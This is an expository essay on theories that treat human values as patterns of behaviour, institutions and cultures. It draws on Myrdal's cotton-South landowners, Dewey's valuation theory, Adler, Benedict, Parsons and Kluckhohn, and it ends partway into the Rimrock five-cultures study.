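# Human values as patterns in behaviour, institutions and social systems

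## What it means to say that a value is a pattern

Values are what people and groups treat as important or worth pursuing, such as honesty, security, freedom or wealth. Psychologists usually favour an inner-state account, in which a value is a belief, goal or need in the mind that helps to cause what a person does. A second family of theories, the pattern account, holds that having a value consists in a recurring pattern of conduct, feeling or social arrangement, and that no separate value lies behind the pattern. Philosophers, anthropologists, economists, systems theorists and sociologists have all produced versions of the pattern account over the past century or so. In 1956 the sociologist Franz Adler classified concepts of value and included a separate class for those that equate values with action.

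The two accounts give different answers only when what a person professes differs from what that person does. *An American Dilemma*, a study of race in the United States by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944), describes such a case from the cotton South. White landowners who gave "the impression of being upright and honest in all their other dealings" took it for granted that they cheated their Black tenants, and sometimes bragged about it. *On the Other Side of Values*, by the sociologists Martin and Lembo (2020), retells the story in a stronger form, in which the landowners earnestly told Myrdal how much honesty mattered to them. Myrdal does not quite report that, but suppose it is true, since it makes the better puzzle. What do these men value, if they sincerely praise honesty and also boast of cheating?

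A tenant farmed the landlord's land for a share of the crop and lived on the landlord's credit until the harvest. The landlord could cheat him because the landlord normally sold the cotton, kept the accounts, and told the tenant at the end of the year what price the crop had fetched and how much he owed. Myrdal thought a tenant who produced his own figures would mostly just infuriate the landlord. Some landlords may not have abused this power. Southerners recognised that a landlord without a reputation for honest dealing had trouble getting and keeping good workers.

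### Two answers about the landowners

The psychologist Milton Rokeach, in a 1973 definition that Martin and Lembo quote, called a value "an enduring belief" that a way of behaving or an end state is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as "desirable transsituational goals" that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles for "a person or other social entity". Transsituational goals apply across situations, which is how Schwartz distinguishes values from needs and attitudes. He counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a liking for blue ties.

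On either definition, the landowner can value honesty and still cheat. He does believe that honesty is preferable, but something else outweighed that belief at settlement time. Schwartz's theory sorts values into ten types. It lists "wealth" under power and "honest" under benevolence, which is concern for people one is often in personal contact with. Concern for all people is a separate type, universalism. A landowner might therefore rate benevolence and power highly and universalism low, which would explain his behaviour. The fit is imperfect, because he presumably dealt often with the tenants living on his land, so benevolence should cover them too. In a later statement of the theory, Schwartz (2022) adds that a trade-off among competing values guides behaviour, and that people seldom notice how their values influence everyday decisions until those values conflict.

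A pattern theorist starts with the whole range of the landowner's behaviour, including whom he pays in full, whose questions about the books he tolerates, what he jokes about, and what would shame him if his neighbours heard of it. If he deals fairly with other white people, cheats Black tenants, and feels no discomfort about the difference, then he values something like honesty among white people, and calling it simply "honesty" is misleading. Sociologists sometimes distinguish espoused values, which people state or endorse, from values in use, which an observer attributes to them based on what they regularly do. A pattern theorist can still take the espoused value into account, because praising honesty is also something the landowner does and is therefore part of the pattern, along with the cheating.

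There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the landowner values honesty. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) considers people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they were not. It argues that these people are in an in-between state, where it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. The landowner could be in a similar state with honesty.

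### Evidence for a value, or the value itself

Nearly everyone who studies values looks at patterns of behaviour, so looking at them does not make someone a pattern theorist. The encyclopedia article *Values*, by the social scientists Williams and Albert, recommends several lines of evidence: what people say they value, what they choose, what they attend to, what they leave implicit, and which conduct they praise or punish. It treats these as "pointers" to values, which are more reliable when they agree. The evidential claim is that patterns are evidence of values, which may themselves be something else. In this article, they are standards that people use in judging.

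The stronger, constitutive claim is that a value consists in the pattern. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2013) defends a claim of this form about attitudes in general, not only beliefs. He argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of being prone to a pattern of action and reaction that ordinary people would recognise as typical of someone with that attitude.

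Suppose two landowners would act, speak and feel alike in every circumstance, including those that never arise. Someone who makes only the evidential claim can suppose that one of them values honesty and the other does not, because different inner states might produce the same pattern. The constitutive claim rules this out, because it holds that having the value consists in having the pattern. In the case of belief, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends the constitutive claim partly on ethical grounds, arguing that judging people by their overall ways of acting and reacting directs attention to what matters most about them and encourages them to examine themselves. A critic could accept all of this and reply that it shows why patterns are important, but not that belief consists in them.

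Anyone making a constitutive claim must also specify which pattern they mean. It could be the landowner's record, meaning what he has actually done, or his dispositions, meaning his tendencies to respond in certain ways if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they do. A shopkeeper in a northern town who has never had unchecked control over anyone's accounts may have a spotless record, yet he might cheat exactly as the planters did if he ran a plantation. He and the planters have different values if values are actual patterns, but if values are dispositions, he may share theirs without ever finding out. The same issue arises with the landlord who pays his tenants fairly only because they would otherwise leave, since his record looks like that of an honest man.

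Defining values by dispositions seems to give more believable results in both cases, and it works better for people who have had few chances to act. But nobody can observe a disposition directly. An observer has to infer what the shopkeeper would do, so the pattern theorist faces much the same difficulty as a psychologist who infers a belief.

### Persons, organisations and societies

So far the pattern has belonged to one man, but a plantation was also a business, with a store, a ledger and a settlement day, and its routines could outlast any owner. Landlords usually charged a flat 10 per cent on advances that ran for only a few months, which came to about 37 per cent a year in a 1934 sample that Myrdal cites. Plantation stores often marked up their prices as well. If an heir dislikes all this but changes nothing, the plantation goes on taking money from its tenants, and on a pattern account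 it still has whatever value that pattern amounts to, despite the heir's different sentiments. A plantation has no feelings of its own, so a pattern account at this level must either leave feeling out or locate it in the people who work there. An inner-state account must either treat an organisation's values as those of its members or explain what it is for a business to hold a belief.

In a whole society, the pattern includes law and folklore. Under the crop-lien laws of most states, a tenant could not dispose of his own share of the cotton until he had paid his rent and repaid his advances. Southerners told "settlement jokes" about cheated tenants. In Myrdal's notes, a businessman who knew the credit dealings of most landlords in his county says that "practically all landlords" cheated their tenants "in one way or another", and a Black landlord admits to doing some of the same things. This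 admission suggests that the pattern was tied to the landlord's position at least as much as to the attitudes of white men.

But the same society also preached liberty, equality, justice and fair opportunity, the ideals that Myrdal called the American Creed. He thought that even a violently prejudiced white Southerner held these ideals, and that they had some effect on the Southerner's conduct. So which pattern is the society's value? The psychologist Oyserman (2015) writes in *Values, Psychology of* that a value system is a set of criteria by which members of a group judge behaviour and apply sanctions, "not a report of actual behavior". On that view the South could value honesty even if most of its landlords cheated. A pattern theorist will ask which conduct Southerners punished, and will notice that the law mostly favoured the landlord.

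At this level, the explanation can also run from social patterns to inner states. The novelist Ralph Ellison, in a review reproduced by Teaching American History, located the clash between the Creed and anti-Black practices "on the social level" and treated the moral conflict in white people's minds as its product. If Ellison is right, the inner states are real, but the social pattern explains them.

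### What people value and what is valuable

"The landowners valued honesty only among themselves" is a description. Someone could establish it by observation, even while finding the landowners contemptible. "Honesty is owed to everyone" is an evaluation, which facts about landowners cannot settle. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, draws this distinction in general terms and urges social scientists to keep descriptive and evaluative claims apart.

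A pattern account is primarily a descriptive theory of what it is for someone to value something. It yields conclusions about what is valuable only with a further premise. Subjectivists supply one by holding that a thing has value because of people's attitudes towards it. If those attitudes are patterns, then patterns determine what is valuable, at least for the people who have them. Objectivists hold that a thing can have value regardless of anyone's attitude, so they can accept the whole pattern account and still say that the landowners valued the wrong things.

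### Four tests

A theory of values should predict conduct, explain it without circularity, allow for people failing to live up to their own values, and account for the authority of values. A value's authority is whatever makes it a reason to act and not merely a description of how people act.

Before settlement, an observer who knows only that a landowner praises honesty will expect him to settle fairly with his Black tenants, and will be wrong. People's advertised opinions, Myrdal wrote, "indicate very inadequately the behavior which can be expected", and psychologists have since measured how closely opinions and behaviour are linked. An observer who knows how the landowner settled in previous years will do better, but only by guessing that this year will resemble the last. Predicting what he will do in new circumstances is a harder test. Suppose he takes on a white tenant with no more power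 to check the books than the Black tenants have. He will pay the man what he owes if he values honesty among white people, but will cheat him too if he values gain wherever it is safe. Both descriptions fit his past conduct equally well, and an account of values is useful here only if an observer can use it to choose between them before the settlement.

Explaining conduct by a value risks being circular when the only evidence for the value is that same conduct. An example is saying that a landowner cheats his tenants because he values dominance over them, when the only evidence that he values dominance is that he cheats them. Martin and Lembo raise this objection to the idea of values in use. If a value is whatever leads someone to do what they tend to do, they argue, then a leech that moves towards skin has values, and so does a rock that rolls downhill. They tolerate a tautology where it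 leads to non-trivial predictions, and their example is "revealed preference", the economists' term for a ranking of options that an observer attributes to an agent from its choices.

They find a related fault in some inner-state explanations. Suppose a theorist says that the landowner's honesty switches off when he deals with outsiders. If the landowner then cheats some white men as well, on the grounds that they do not deserve full honesty either, the theorist will have to add another exception. Eventually the principle is just a list of the occasions when he was honest. Either account needs evidence of the value that is independent of the conduct it explains, which might come from the landowner's jokes or his reaction when a neighbour cheats someone.

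People fail to live up to their own values, or at least they say they do. This is easy to describe if a value is an inner state, because a person can keep a belief while acting against it. But if a man's values are the pattern in his conduct, then any cheating he does is part of that pattern, and he has not failed at anything. To explain failure, a pattern theorist has to distinguish lapses from exceptions that the value allows, presumably by what accompanies them. A man who lapses hides what he did, feels bad about it or tries to make amends. If he brags about it instead, the act looks like an exception.

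Myrdal thought that the conflicting valuations "are also held by the same person", so that behaviour is normally a moral compromise between them. He avoided the word "value" because it suggested to him something solid and homogeneous. He also thought that a valuation someone pushes out of mind still shifts their conduct somewhat in its direction, and that people adopt false beliefs about Black Americans partly to hide the conflict from themselves. An observer can therefore look for such beliefs as possible signs of a suppressed valuation. A landowner with no commitment at all to treating his tenants honestly would not need a story about why they deserved what they got.

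Authority is the hardest of the four to state. Imagine a tenant who tells the landowner, "You believe in honesty, so you ought to pay what you owe." Myrdal describes moral criticism in roughly this way, as an appeal to valuations that the other person holds but is keeping out of view. He adds that Americans agree, in the abstract, that more general valuations rank above narrower ones, and that religion and national legislation support the general ones. This may well explain why the tenant's words could make the landowner uncomfortable, but it is less clear that it explains why he should pay. That most people rank honesty highly is one more fact about a pattern, and the landowner can still ask why he should go along with it. The inner-state account does not obviously do better. Telling him that he believes honesty to be preferable only reports a fact about his mind, and he can ask why he should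 act on that belief when it costs him money.

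## Values identified with conduct, 1914 to 1956

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *The Definition of Value* (1914), argued that an object has value in so far as it fulfils an interest. By "interest" he meant any liking or disliking, which he described partly as the effort organisms make to keep or get some things and to avoid or get rid of others. An interest could also be dispositional, so presumably a person can have one while asleep. Perry gave a more exact account in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, a chapter of his later book *Realms of Value*. Something is the object of an interest when expecting it leads someone to act to bring it about or prevent it. Peace therefore has value if people do certain things because they expect those things to lead to peace.

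Perry's theory covers what is valuable as well as what people value. "To like or dislike an object", he wrote, "is to create that object's value." Anybody's liking counts, so someone who hates opera can establish that it has value by observing that other people like it, much as a stranger can establish that a man is somebody's brother.

Value of this kind still depends on a valuing subject. Perry defended this dependence by contrasting value with colour. When we try to locate the blue of the sky, we do not find it in ourselves, but when we try to locate the tedium of a meeting, we find our own boredom. The subject's thoughts matter as well as the subject's behaviour. Perry noted that a poor man can be satisfied because he is convinced he will be rich, and an observer unaware of this conviction would struggle to say what had satisfied him. Perry therefore moved value some way towards conduct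 but kept expectation and belief in the definition.

An obvious objection to "any interest" is that some interests are bad. Most people would say that the drug an addict craves is bad because the craving is bad. Perry replied that the craving gives the drug value, but that the craving can have negative value for the addict's other interests, such as health. In 1914 he held that one interest outranks another only by fulfilling more interest in total. This avoids circularity, but it makes the value of the addict's recovery depend on the total interest it fulfills.

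### Dewey's steps, with a case

For Perry, judging that something has value means observing that someone has an interest in it, which is a factual judgement like any other. The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey thought that such judgements do more, because people make them to decide what to go on valuing. He set out the theory in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates the theory with a person who cannot digest lactose.

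In Dewey's vocabulary, a person who often eats ice cream without thinking about it prizes it, which means that she tends to go after it and consume it. Prizing does not require any idea of the thing prized. A baby prizes human voices when it turns towards them, and habits such as picking up a fork to eat are also a kind of prizing. By 1939 Dewey doubted whether prizing needed an inner emotional side.

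Suppose someone who prizes ice cream notices that it gives her a stomach ache. Dewey wrote that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter", meaning a lack, a conflict or some other trouble that a change in conditions could remove. If ice cream had never hurt her, she would have gone on prizing it without having anything to decide.

The problem leads her to appraise, which means asking whether she should go on prizing what she prizes. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She thinks through each option, including whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good.

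She decides that the pills are a nuisance and that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good. This gives her what Dewey called an end-in-view, an idea of a result that directs what she does next. He also called this a desire, so desire in his sense is closer to a plan than an urge. In a 1938 essay on means and ends, Dewey compared an end-in-view to a man's idea of a house he is going to build, which guides the building but is not the finished house.

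Finally she buys the new ice cream and eats it. Her judgement was in effect a prediction that she would like the results, and it could be wrong. If the stomach ache continues, she may have to reconsider whether lactose was the cause. If the plan works, her end has changed as well as her means. She now wants lactose-free ice cream, and she can say why. When another problem arises, she can appraise this new liking too.

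Dewey thought that an observer could follow most of this from outside. In a passage quoted in McDonald's *Dewey's Theory of Values*, he proposed to measure how much a person values an end by the trouble he takes over the means to it, however precious he may say it is. By this measure, a landowner who praises honesty but takes no trouble over his tenants' accounts does not much value honesty towards them. A weakness of the measure is that care also depends on how hard the thing is to get. Someone who lives beside a lake takes no trouble to reach it, but may value it as much as a walker who has to bridge a ditch on the way.

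One might also object that appraisal creates nothing new, and that the woman merely added up her existing preferences. Dewey answered with the example of a man buying a suit. The man usually cares about price and durability and not much about style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. His usual priorities may be wrong for this purchase, and he cannot tell how much style should matter until he has looked at the actual suits and thought about how he will use one. A critic can still say that the man wanted a better-paid job all along, and that his new priorities follow from that. Dewey would presumably accept this for the day of the purchase, and add that the man can appraise his wish for the job on some other day.

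### Against private feeling and fixed ends

Dewey rejected the view that a value is a private feeling of pleasure, partly because he thought it misdescribed enjoyment. A person enjoying an ice cream rolls it around on her tongue, notices its texture and bites the cone, and these activities are part of the pleasure. Another reason, according to McDonald, was that nobody else can observe what private, introspective theories describe, so it cannot be studied scientifically.

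Dewey had a further reason, which separates him from Perry. On Perry's definition, ice cream has value for the woman as soon as she likes it. Dewey held that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". In his view, her enjoyment is a candidate for being a value and becomes one if it survives appraisal.

Dewey accepted that people enjoy things for their own sake, but he rejected the view that some things have a fixed intrinsic value, which they keep in all circumstances and which conduct ought to aim at. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education*, he describes a man who at different times enjoys conversation, a symphony, a meal, a book and earning money. Each has its own place in the man's life, and the question of which is worth more comes up only when he has to give up one for another. Dewey thought that no ranking made in advance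 would settle it then. Suppose someone walking to a lake reaches a deep ditch, and the only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end. She has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She would be foolish to consider only how to cross, and not whether to keep going to the lake.

General ends such as health have a place in Dewey's theory. McDonald explains that people form the idea of health by generalising from many cases of disease and cure, then use it to investigate new cases. McDonald concludes that Dewey refined the notion of intrinsic value rather than abandoning it.

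The standard objection is that if means are judged by ends, and those ends by further ends, the judging must stop somewhere, so at least one end has to be fixed. Dewey agreed that it must stop. Judgement, he wrote, "at some point runs against the brute act of holding something dear". The walker does not question her fear of injury while she looks at the log. But Dewey denied that judgement always stops at the same place, since she can ask on another occasion whether she is too timid. I think this is enough to answer the regress, because a person making a decision needs a stopping point only for that decision.

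It is less clear that Dewey can explain why a value has authority over someone who has no trouble to remove. The woman has a reason to change her habit because she dislikes the stomach ache, but the cheating landowner's habits may serve him very well. Dewey did not think this put the landowner in the right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey wanted people to revise their value judgements in the light of the consequences for everyone, and he traced claims of right to demands that other people make with society's backing. In the cotton South, however, society mostly backed the landowner. The tenant would have to appeal to the wider consequences, and Dewey's tests do not obviously give the landowner a reason to care about those.

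### Does the theory slide into subjectivity or idealism?

Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, raised a different complaint, asking whether prizing and appraising differ in kind or only in degree. If they differ in kind, Dewey has to explain how thinking about a value connects to the unthinking experience that came before it. If they differ only in degree, one may be reduced to the other. Either all valuing would then be immediate feeling, which makes the theory subjective after all, or thought would make up the whole of reality, which is a form of idealism.

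Dewey eventually decided that prizing and appraising differ in degree. In a 1949 footnote he described them as phases of one development, and admitted that he had earlier separated them too sharply. Eames then found passages in Dewey to support both of the unwelcome readings, the subjective and the idealist. On the subjective side, Dewey treated both prizing and the shock of trouble as things a person immediately feels, and he said that a toothache and the knowledge of it are both centred in an organism. On the idealist side, he described ends-in-view as ideas, and wrote that without thought enjoyments are only "problematic goods".

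Eames thought both readings were mistaken and Dewey was partly to blame. Eames's remedy was a principle from elsewhere in Dewey's philosophy, that experience contains real connections between things. A feeling has causes and consequences outside the person who has it, so calling it purely subjective ignores those connections. Likewise, an idea about value has to lead to some operation on actual things before it can settle anything.

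The ice cream case suggests that this rescue mostly works. The woman's stomach ache is hers, but lactose causes it whether or not she knows that, and she can be wrong about what will stop it. Her plan is an idea, but it solves nothing until she eats the other ice cream. The connections do not remove her part in deciding whether the result is satisfactory, though. Someone else with the same reaction to lactose might prefer the old ice cream and put up with the pain. So Eames can show that a value is not confined within a person, but it still depends on what that person finds acceptable, as it did for Perry.

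### Adler's argument by elimination

Dewey distinguished what people pursue from what they would still pursue after thinking about it. The sociologist Franz Adler identified values with behaviour more directly. In *The Value Concept in Sociology* (1956), he listed four things a value might be: an absolute, something in objects, something inside people, or the same thing as their behaviour. He gave a reason for setting aside each of the first three.

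An absolute value would hold whatever anyone thought or did, as some people believe justice does. Adler objected that science has no access to absolutes.

Some sociologists held that values are in objects. Howard Becker defined a value in 1950 as "any object of any need", according to Luigi Tomasi in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. Adler replied that nobody can discover an object's value apart from how people behave towards it. A chemist can measure the purity of gold, for example, but has to watch people mine, hoard and steal it to find out that they value it.

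Other sociologists treated values as internal states. Kimball Young, whom Tomasi also cites, defined a value in 1949 as a combination of ideas and attitudes that ranks a person's motives and goals. Adler answered that nobody can observe internal states apart from action. He concluded that "what people do is all that can be known about their values", and that sociologists needed no other concept of value.

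The same movement can mean different things. A raised hand is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom. Adler tried to account for such differences without appealing to what the person has in mind. He defined the meaning of an action as the probability that other events will come before it, with it or after it. In modern notation, the meaning of an action *a* is a set of probabilities P(*e* | *a*), one for each related event *e*. A raised hand often comes before a payment at an auction and before a question in a classroom. He likewise treated norms as sets of verbal and non-verbal behaviour. In *A Unit Concept for Sociology* (1960) he proposed a basic unit for the social sciences, the "behavior item", which is the smallest meaningful thing that an observer can see an organism do.

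These probabilities help predict what usually happens, but they are less useful when circumstances change, as when the landowner takes on his first white tenant. They also leave out authority. If a norm is a set of things people say and do, we can describe what usually prompts someone to say "you ought to pay" and what usually follows, but we can't ask whether the statement is correct. Martin and Lembo think that sociologists who treated values as behaviour patterns ran into trouble over this difference between a value existing and being valid.

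Adler's reasons concern what observers can find out, but his conclusion concerns what values are. Geologists learn about the Earth's core from earthquake waves recorded at the surface, but this doesn't mean the core consists of waves. To get from "observers learn about inner states only through action" to "values are action", Adler needs another premise, perhaps that only things observers can detect directly exist, which few scientists would accept. His elimination also works only if his list of four is complete, and Perry had already described a value as a relation between an object and someone's interest, which does not clearly match any of the four.

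Adler's argument works better as advice about method. If sociologists can describe and predict everything they want to without mentioning inner values, they have no need to mention them. The comparison with geology supports the inner-state account only if psychologists have a theory of values that predicts conduct nobody has yet seen, as a theory of the earth's core predicts new measurements. Whether Adler's advice is good therefore depends on what an observer who follows it would miss. Williams, in his part of the encyclopedia article *Values*, held that some values are hidden by conformity or repression, and he recommended clinical interviews and specially designed experiments to reveal them. Adler could use the same methods, since interviews and experiments also record behaviour, but he would have to say that the values did not exist until the subject responded.

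### The prisoner

A prisoner may value freedom but have no chance of escape, parole or appeal. He gets up when the bell rings, does his work and obeys the guards. The man in the next cell spends his days in exactly the same way, but he has come to like prison and would not leave if he could. If values are what people do, the two men have the same values.

Adler could reply that the first man probably does something to show the difference, such as complaining, writing letters or counting the days, and that verbal behaviour counts as behaviour. In real prisons this would often be enough. But the man might keep quiet, because talking about freedom makes the years feel longer, and do nothing else to show the difference. Dewey's measure does not help either, because the man has no means to freedom that he could take care over. If a desire is something like a plan, he may not even have a desire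 for freedom in Dewey's sense. Economists who infer a ranking from choices have a similar difficulty, because he has no relevant choices to make.

The natural answer is that the two men have different dispositions. If someone unlocked the doors, the first man would walk out and his neighbour would stay, and this is a real difference between them now, even if the doors stay locked until both die. Perry had allowed for dispositional interests in 1914, and Dewey thought of habits as dispositions too. Adler's probabilities can also be read as dispositions if they include how likely a man would be to leave given an open door, but then they cover things that nobody in the prison has done or will do. Adler set aside inner states because nobody can observe them apart from action. The same is true of an untested disposition, so he cannot use this answer to the prisoner without giving up his argument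 against inner states.

A pattern theorist who does not share Adler's reasons can use dispositions freely, but the right one is hard to state. The prisoner might stay in his cell with the door open because he suspected a trap or would not leave a sick friend. To exclude such cases, the theorist must say that he would leave if he believed it was safe and had no stronger reason to stay. Beliefs and reasons belong to the inner-state account, so the theorist must either accept them as part of the explanation or show that they are also patterns of disposition.

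A prisoner who has been inside for thirty years might panic at an open door and refuse to leave, yet have longed for freedom every day. A theory that mentions only outward conduct, even with dispositions added, would wrongly imply that he does not value freedom. A broader theory, of the kind Schwitzgebel defends for attitudes in general, can account for him because it also includes what he is prone to feel and imagine. He may daydream about walking by the sea, or feel a pang when another man goes home. On this account he values freedom, though not in every respect in which a person can value it, and much of the evidence is known only to him.

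## Values as patterns of cultures and social systems, 1934 to 2013

The prisoner presumably learned from other people to care about freedom. From the 1930s, anthropologists and sociologists tried to describe the values that whole peoples share, and many of them treated these values as patterns. In *Patterns of Culture*, the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict (1934) described a culture as "a more or less consistent pattern of thought and action", and said that an individual is one too. She thought that a well-integrated culture develops characteristic purposes, and that its members gradually reshape their customs to suit those purposes.

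Benedict held that an observer cannot understand a custom in isolation. She compared combined customs to gunpowder, whose behaviour nobody could work out by studying sulphur, charcoal and saltpetre separately. In most of Native North America, people sought supernatural power in dreams or visions. Among the plateau tribes of British Columbia, boys and girls went into the mountains at adolescence to find a guardian spirit, and the spirit a boy met determined whether he became a warrior, a hunter or a gambler. The Osage believed that an ancestor of each clan had received the vision and that his descendants inherited its blessings. Among the Shasta of California, only women had visions, which came as violent seizures and marked them as shamans. Someone who knew only that a people sought visions would therefore know very little about what they valued.

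Benedict's first extended case was the Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico. She wrote that they valued "sobriety and inoffensiveness above all other virtues" and that ritual interested them more than anything else. Most grown men probably spent most of their waking lives on it. If a priest's retreat brought no rain, villagers spent two weeks discussing what he might have done wrong. They talked more about a new feather on a dancer's mask than about sheep, gardens or divorce.

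Benedict often wrote as if a culture had intentions, but she warned readers not to take this literally. Her analogy was Gothic architecture. Medieval builders began with a slight preference for height and light, and their successors dropped whatever clashed with it and invented things that suited it. The finished style looks planned, yet "there was no conscious choice, and no purpose". She thought cultures become integrated in the same way, through "unconscious canons of choice".

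If so, a people's values are the overall character of their customs, which is the constitutive claim applied to a whole culture. The values then do little to explain the customs. Zuni sobriety cannot have produced Zuni rituals if it is only what those rituals and the rest of Zuni life have in common. Knowing of this sobriety might still help an observer predict which foreign customs the Zuni would adopt and how they would alter them. Benedict noted that the Pueblos had remodelled whatever they took from white Americans to fit their own attitudes. This is relevant evidence, but it would be stronger if she had predicted the changes.

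Benedict sharply criticised the German historian Oswald Spengler for summing up the modern West as "Faustian", meaning that its people long for the infinite and see life as a struggle. She replied that one could just as convincingly call Westerners extroverts, who rush about inventing, governing and catching trains. She believed that small, homogeneous societies were easier to characterise, but the same difficulty can arise there. South-western Pueblo potters made fine everyday pottery but crude sacred bowls, despite their people's devotion to ritual. Benedict explained that religion required only that a bowl show a frog, for example, so the potter didn't need to draw it well. If the sacred bowls had been the finest, she could have cited them as further proof of devotion.

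*Benedict Publishes Patterns of Culture* (Helweg, 2023) notes that critics found Benedict's approach impressionistic. According to the encyclopedia article *Benedict, Ruth*, she had done no fieldwork in her other two cultures, the Kwakiutl and Dobu, and took her label for the Kwakiutl, "megalomaniac", from abnormal psychology. *The Science of Culture* (2014), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds introducing another of her essays, objects that she portrayed indigenous people as obsessively elaborating a pattern they were unaware of and made them sound "almost mentally ill".

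### Parsons on roles and shared values

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons tried to explain how shared values shape what individuals do. His *Action Systems and Social Systems* (1971) divides societies into values, norms, collectivities and roles. To take an example that is not his, suppose people in a society think medical care should go to those who need it most. This is a value, which Parsons defined as a conception of a desirable type of social system. A norm is more specific, such as a rule that emergency doctors see the sickest patient first. A hospital is a collectivity, a group with definite members who do different jobs. "Doctor" is a role, which consists of what patients and colleagues expect of anyone who holds it.

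For Parsons, a value is institutionalised only to the extent that people put it into practice in particular groups and roles. If every hospital treated the richest patients first, care according to need might still be a popular ideal, but not an institutionalised value. People also internalise values, so that a well-trained doctor wants to see the sickest patient first and would feel bad about doing otherwise. Parsons held that such a norm belongs to both the doctor's personality and the society, in a zone where the two systems overlap, and he thought it was a mistake to ask which one it belongs to.

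Parsons considered this overlap essential to any lasting society. If people only pursued their own ends as efficiently as possible, he argued, they would end up in the war of all against all that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. They avoid this because they have learned to want roughly what their roles require. He knew that the fit is never perfect, and compared complete integration to a frictionless machine.

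Parsons thought that every system of action has to do four things: adapt to its environment, attain goals, coordinate its parts, and maintain its pattern. Keeping shared values going is part of the fourth, which he called pattern maintenance. McGraw Hill's *Integrative Efforts*, a textbook chapter, explains it as providing and renewing people's motivation and the cultural patterns that motivate them. For the hospital, medical schools do some of this when they teach students whom to treat first, and so do senior doctors when they reprimand a junior who gets it wrong. People therefore actively maintain a "pattern" in Parsons's sense, an idea that later theorists of feedback developed in their own way.

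Martin and Lembo describe Parsons's values as abstract principles at the top of a hierarchy, which people make more and more concrete until they reach particular actions. His theory implied, as a first approximation, that people do what they ought to do, which is a large assumption. If a society would break down without shared values, that is a reason to look for them, but it does not show that any given society has them or that its members agree as much as the theory needs.

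Even when people perform their roles, an observer cannot infer their values directly from their conduct. According to Parsons, this is because people hold different combinations of roles, have interests outside those roles, and differ in temperament, so the same conduct may suit one person and strain another. One doctor may see the sickest patient first out of compassion, and another because she wants to become head of the department. Their shared behaviour is evidence of what the hospital has institutionalised, but much weaker evidence of what either doctor cares about.

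Parsons's criterion also applies to Myrdal's cotton South. Honest dealing was presumably institutionalised among white people, who could enforce it against one another, but it was at most an ideal for Black tenants, who could not enforce it. A Parsonian could therefore say which of the South's professed values were institutionalised, and where. But cheating Black tenants was also a settled practice backed by the law, so a Parsonian has to ask what conception of a desirable society it expressed. White supremacy is an obvious candidate, and it can qualify because Parsons's definition does not require an institutionalised value to be good.

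### Kluckhohn's definition

In a volume that Parsons co-edited, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn wrote the definition of value that social scientists of the period cited most. *Values and Value-Orientations* (Kluckhohn, 1951) defines a value as a conception of the desirable that "influences the selection from available modes, means, and ends of action". The conception may be "explicit or implicit", and "distinctive of an individual or characteristic of a group".

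Kluckhohn used "the desirable" to mean what people think it right or proper to want, as opposed to what they happen to want. If Smith likes spinach better than broccoli, that is only a preference, but it becomes a value if he defends it by pointing to the vitamins in spinach. A value can also conflict with a desire, as when a football player desperately wants to get drunk after his first big game but holds back out of loyalty to his team. This distinction separates Kluckhohn from Perry, who held that any liking gives its object value.

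Kluckhohn described a "conception" in two ways that are hard to combine. He said that a value is an abstraction that an observer infers from what people say and do, and that it is no more directly observable than a culture. He also said that values are ideas "within" individuals that prompt them to act, and that a value is in some sense built into the nervous system of the person who holds it. A demographer may calculate that the average family in a town has 2.3 children, but the average does not influence any couple's decision to have another. If a value influences what somebody selects, it has to be something in or around that person, not only an observer's summary of the selections.

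Kluckhohn mostly treated an individual's values as inner states and patterns as evidence of them. He compared a value to a physical force, observable only through its effects, and insisted that choices and statements about the desirable are only manifestations of values. His account of group values was closer to a pattern account. He wrote that no two members of a society have identical values, and that a group's value system is a statement of central tendencies across its members. On this view, a group's value is a statistical summary, like the average number of children per family, and only the members' own versions of it can influence anyone. His definition covers both individuals and groups, which may be one reason it was so widely acceptable.

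Kluckhohn included implicit values because of his fieldwork among the Navajo. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) quotes him calling "implicit culture" his most important theoretical contribution and saying that he could not make sense of various facts about the Navajo without it. Some of these facts concerned what he called fear of closure. Navajo potters and basket makers never joined the ends of a coil. Weavers and silversmiths left an opening in every design for a spirit to get out. A ceremonial practitioner never taught an apprentice everything he knew, and husbands and wives deliberately held something back from each other. Kluckhohn inferred a single value behind all these practices, although the Navajo did not usually state it.

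An observer with enough imagination could find a common theme in almost any set of customs, so Kluckhohn added a test. The observer must put the implicit value into words that the people concerned can understand and then accept or reject. This test excludes Martin and Lembo's leech. It also gives the Navajo a say in how their values are described, which the Zuni did not have when Benedict attributed unconscious canons to them. The test can still mislead, because a weaver who agrees that one should never quite finish things may be recognising her own value or may just find the anthropologist's suggestion appealing. Kluckhohn reported a hypothesis from a research group at Cornell that studying people's values directly changes them.

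He also disagreed with those who trust conduct more than words. He wrote that people "often lie by their acts and tell the truth with words". A man who lies under unusual stress, for example, may still value truth in the rest of his life. He thought the way to check a description of someone's values was to see whether it helped predict what they did.

### Five cultures in New Mexico

Kluckhohn was able to apply these ideas in the Harvard Comparative Study of Values in Five Cultures, which ran from 1949 to 1955 in an area of western New Mexico that the project called Rimrock. Navajo, Zuni, Spanish-Americans, Mormons and Texan homesteaders all lived there in much the same dry environment, so the researchers hoped to see what difference values made. In *A Study of Values*, a 1956 report in Scientific American, project members Evon Vogt and John Roberts describe the aim as finding connections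 between these peoples' values and their ways of life.

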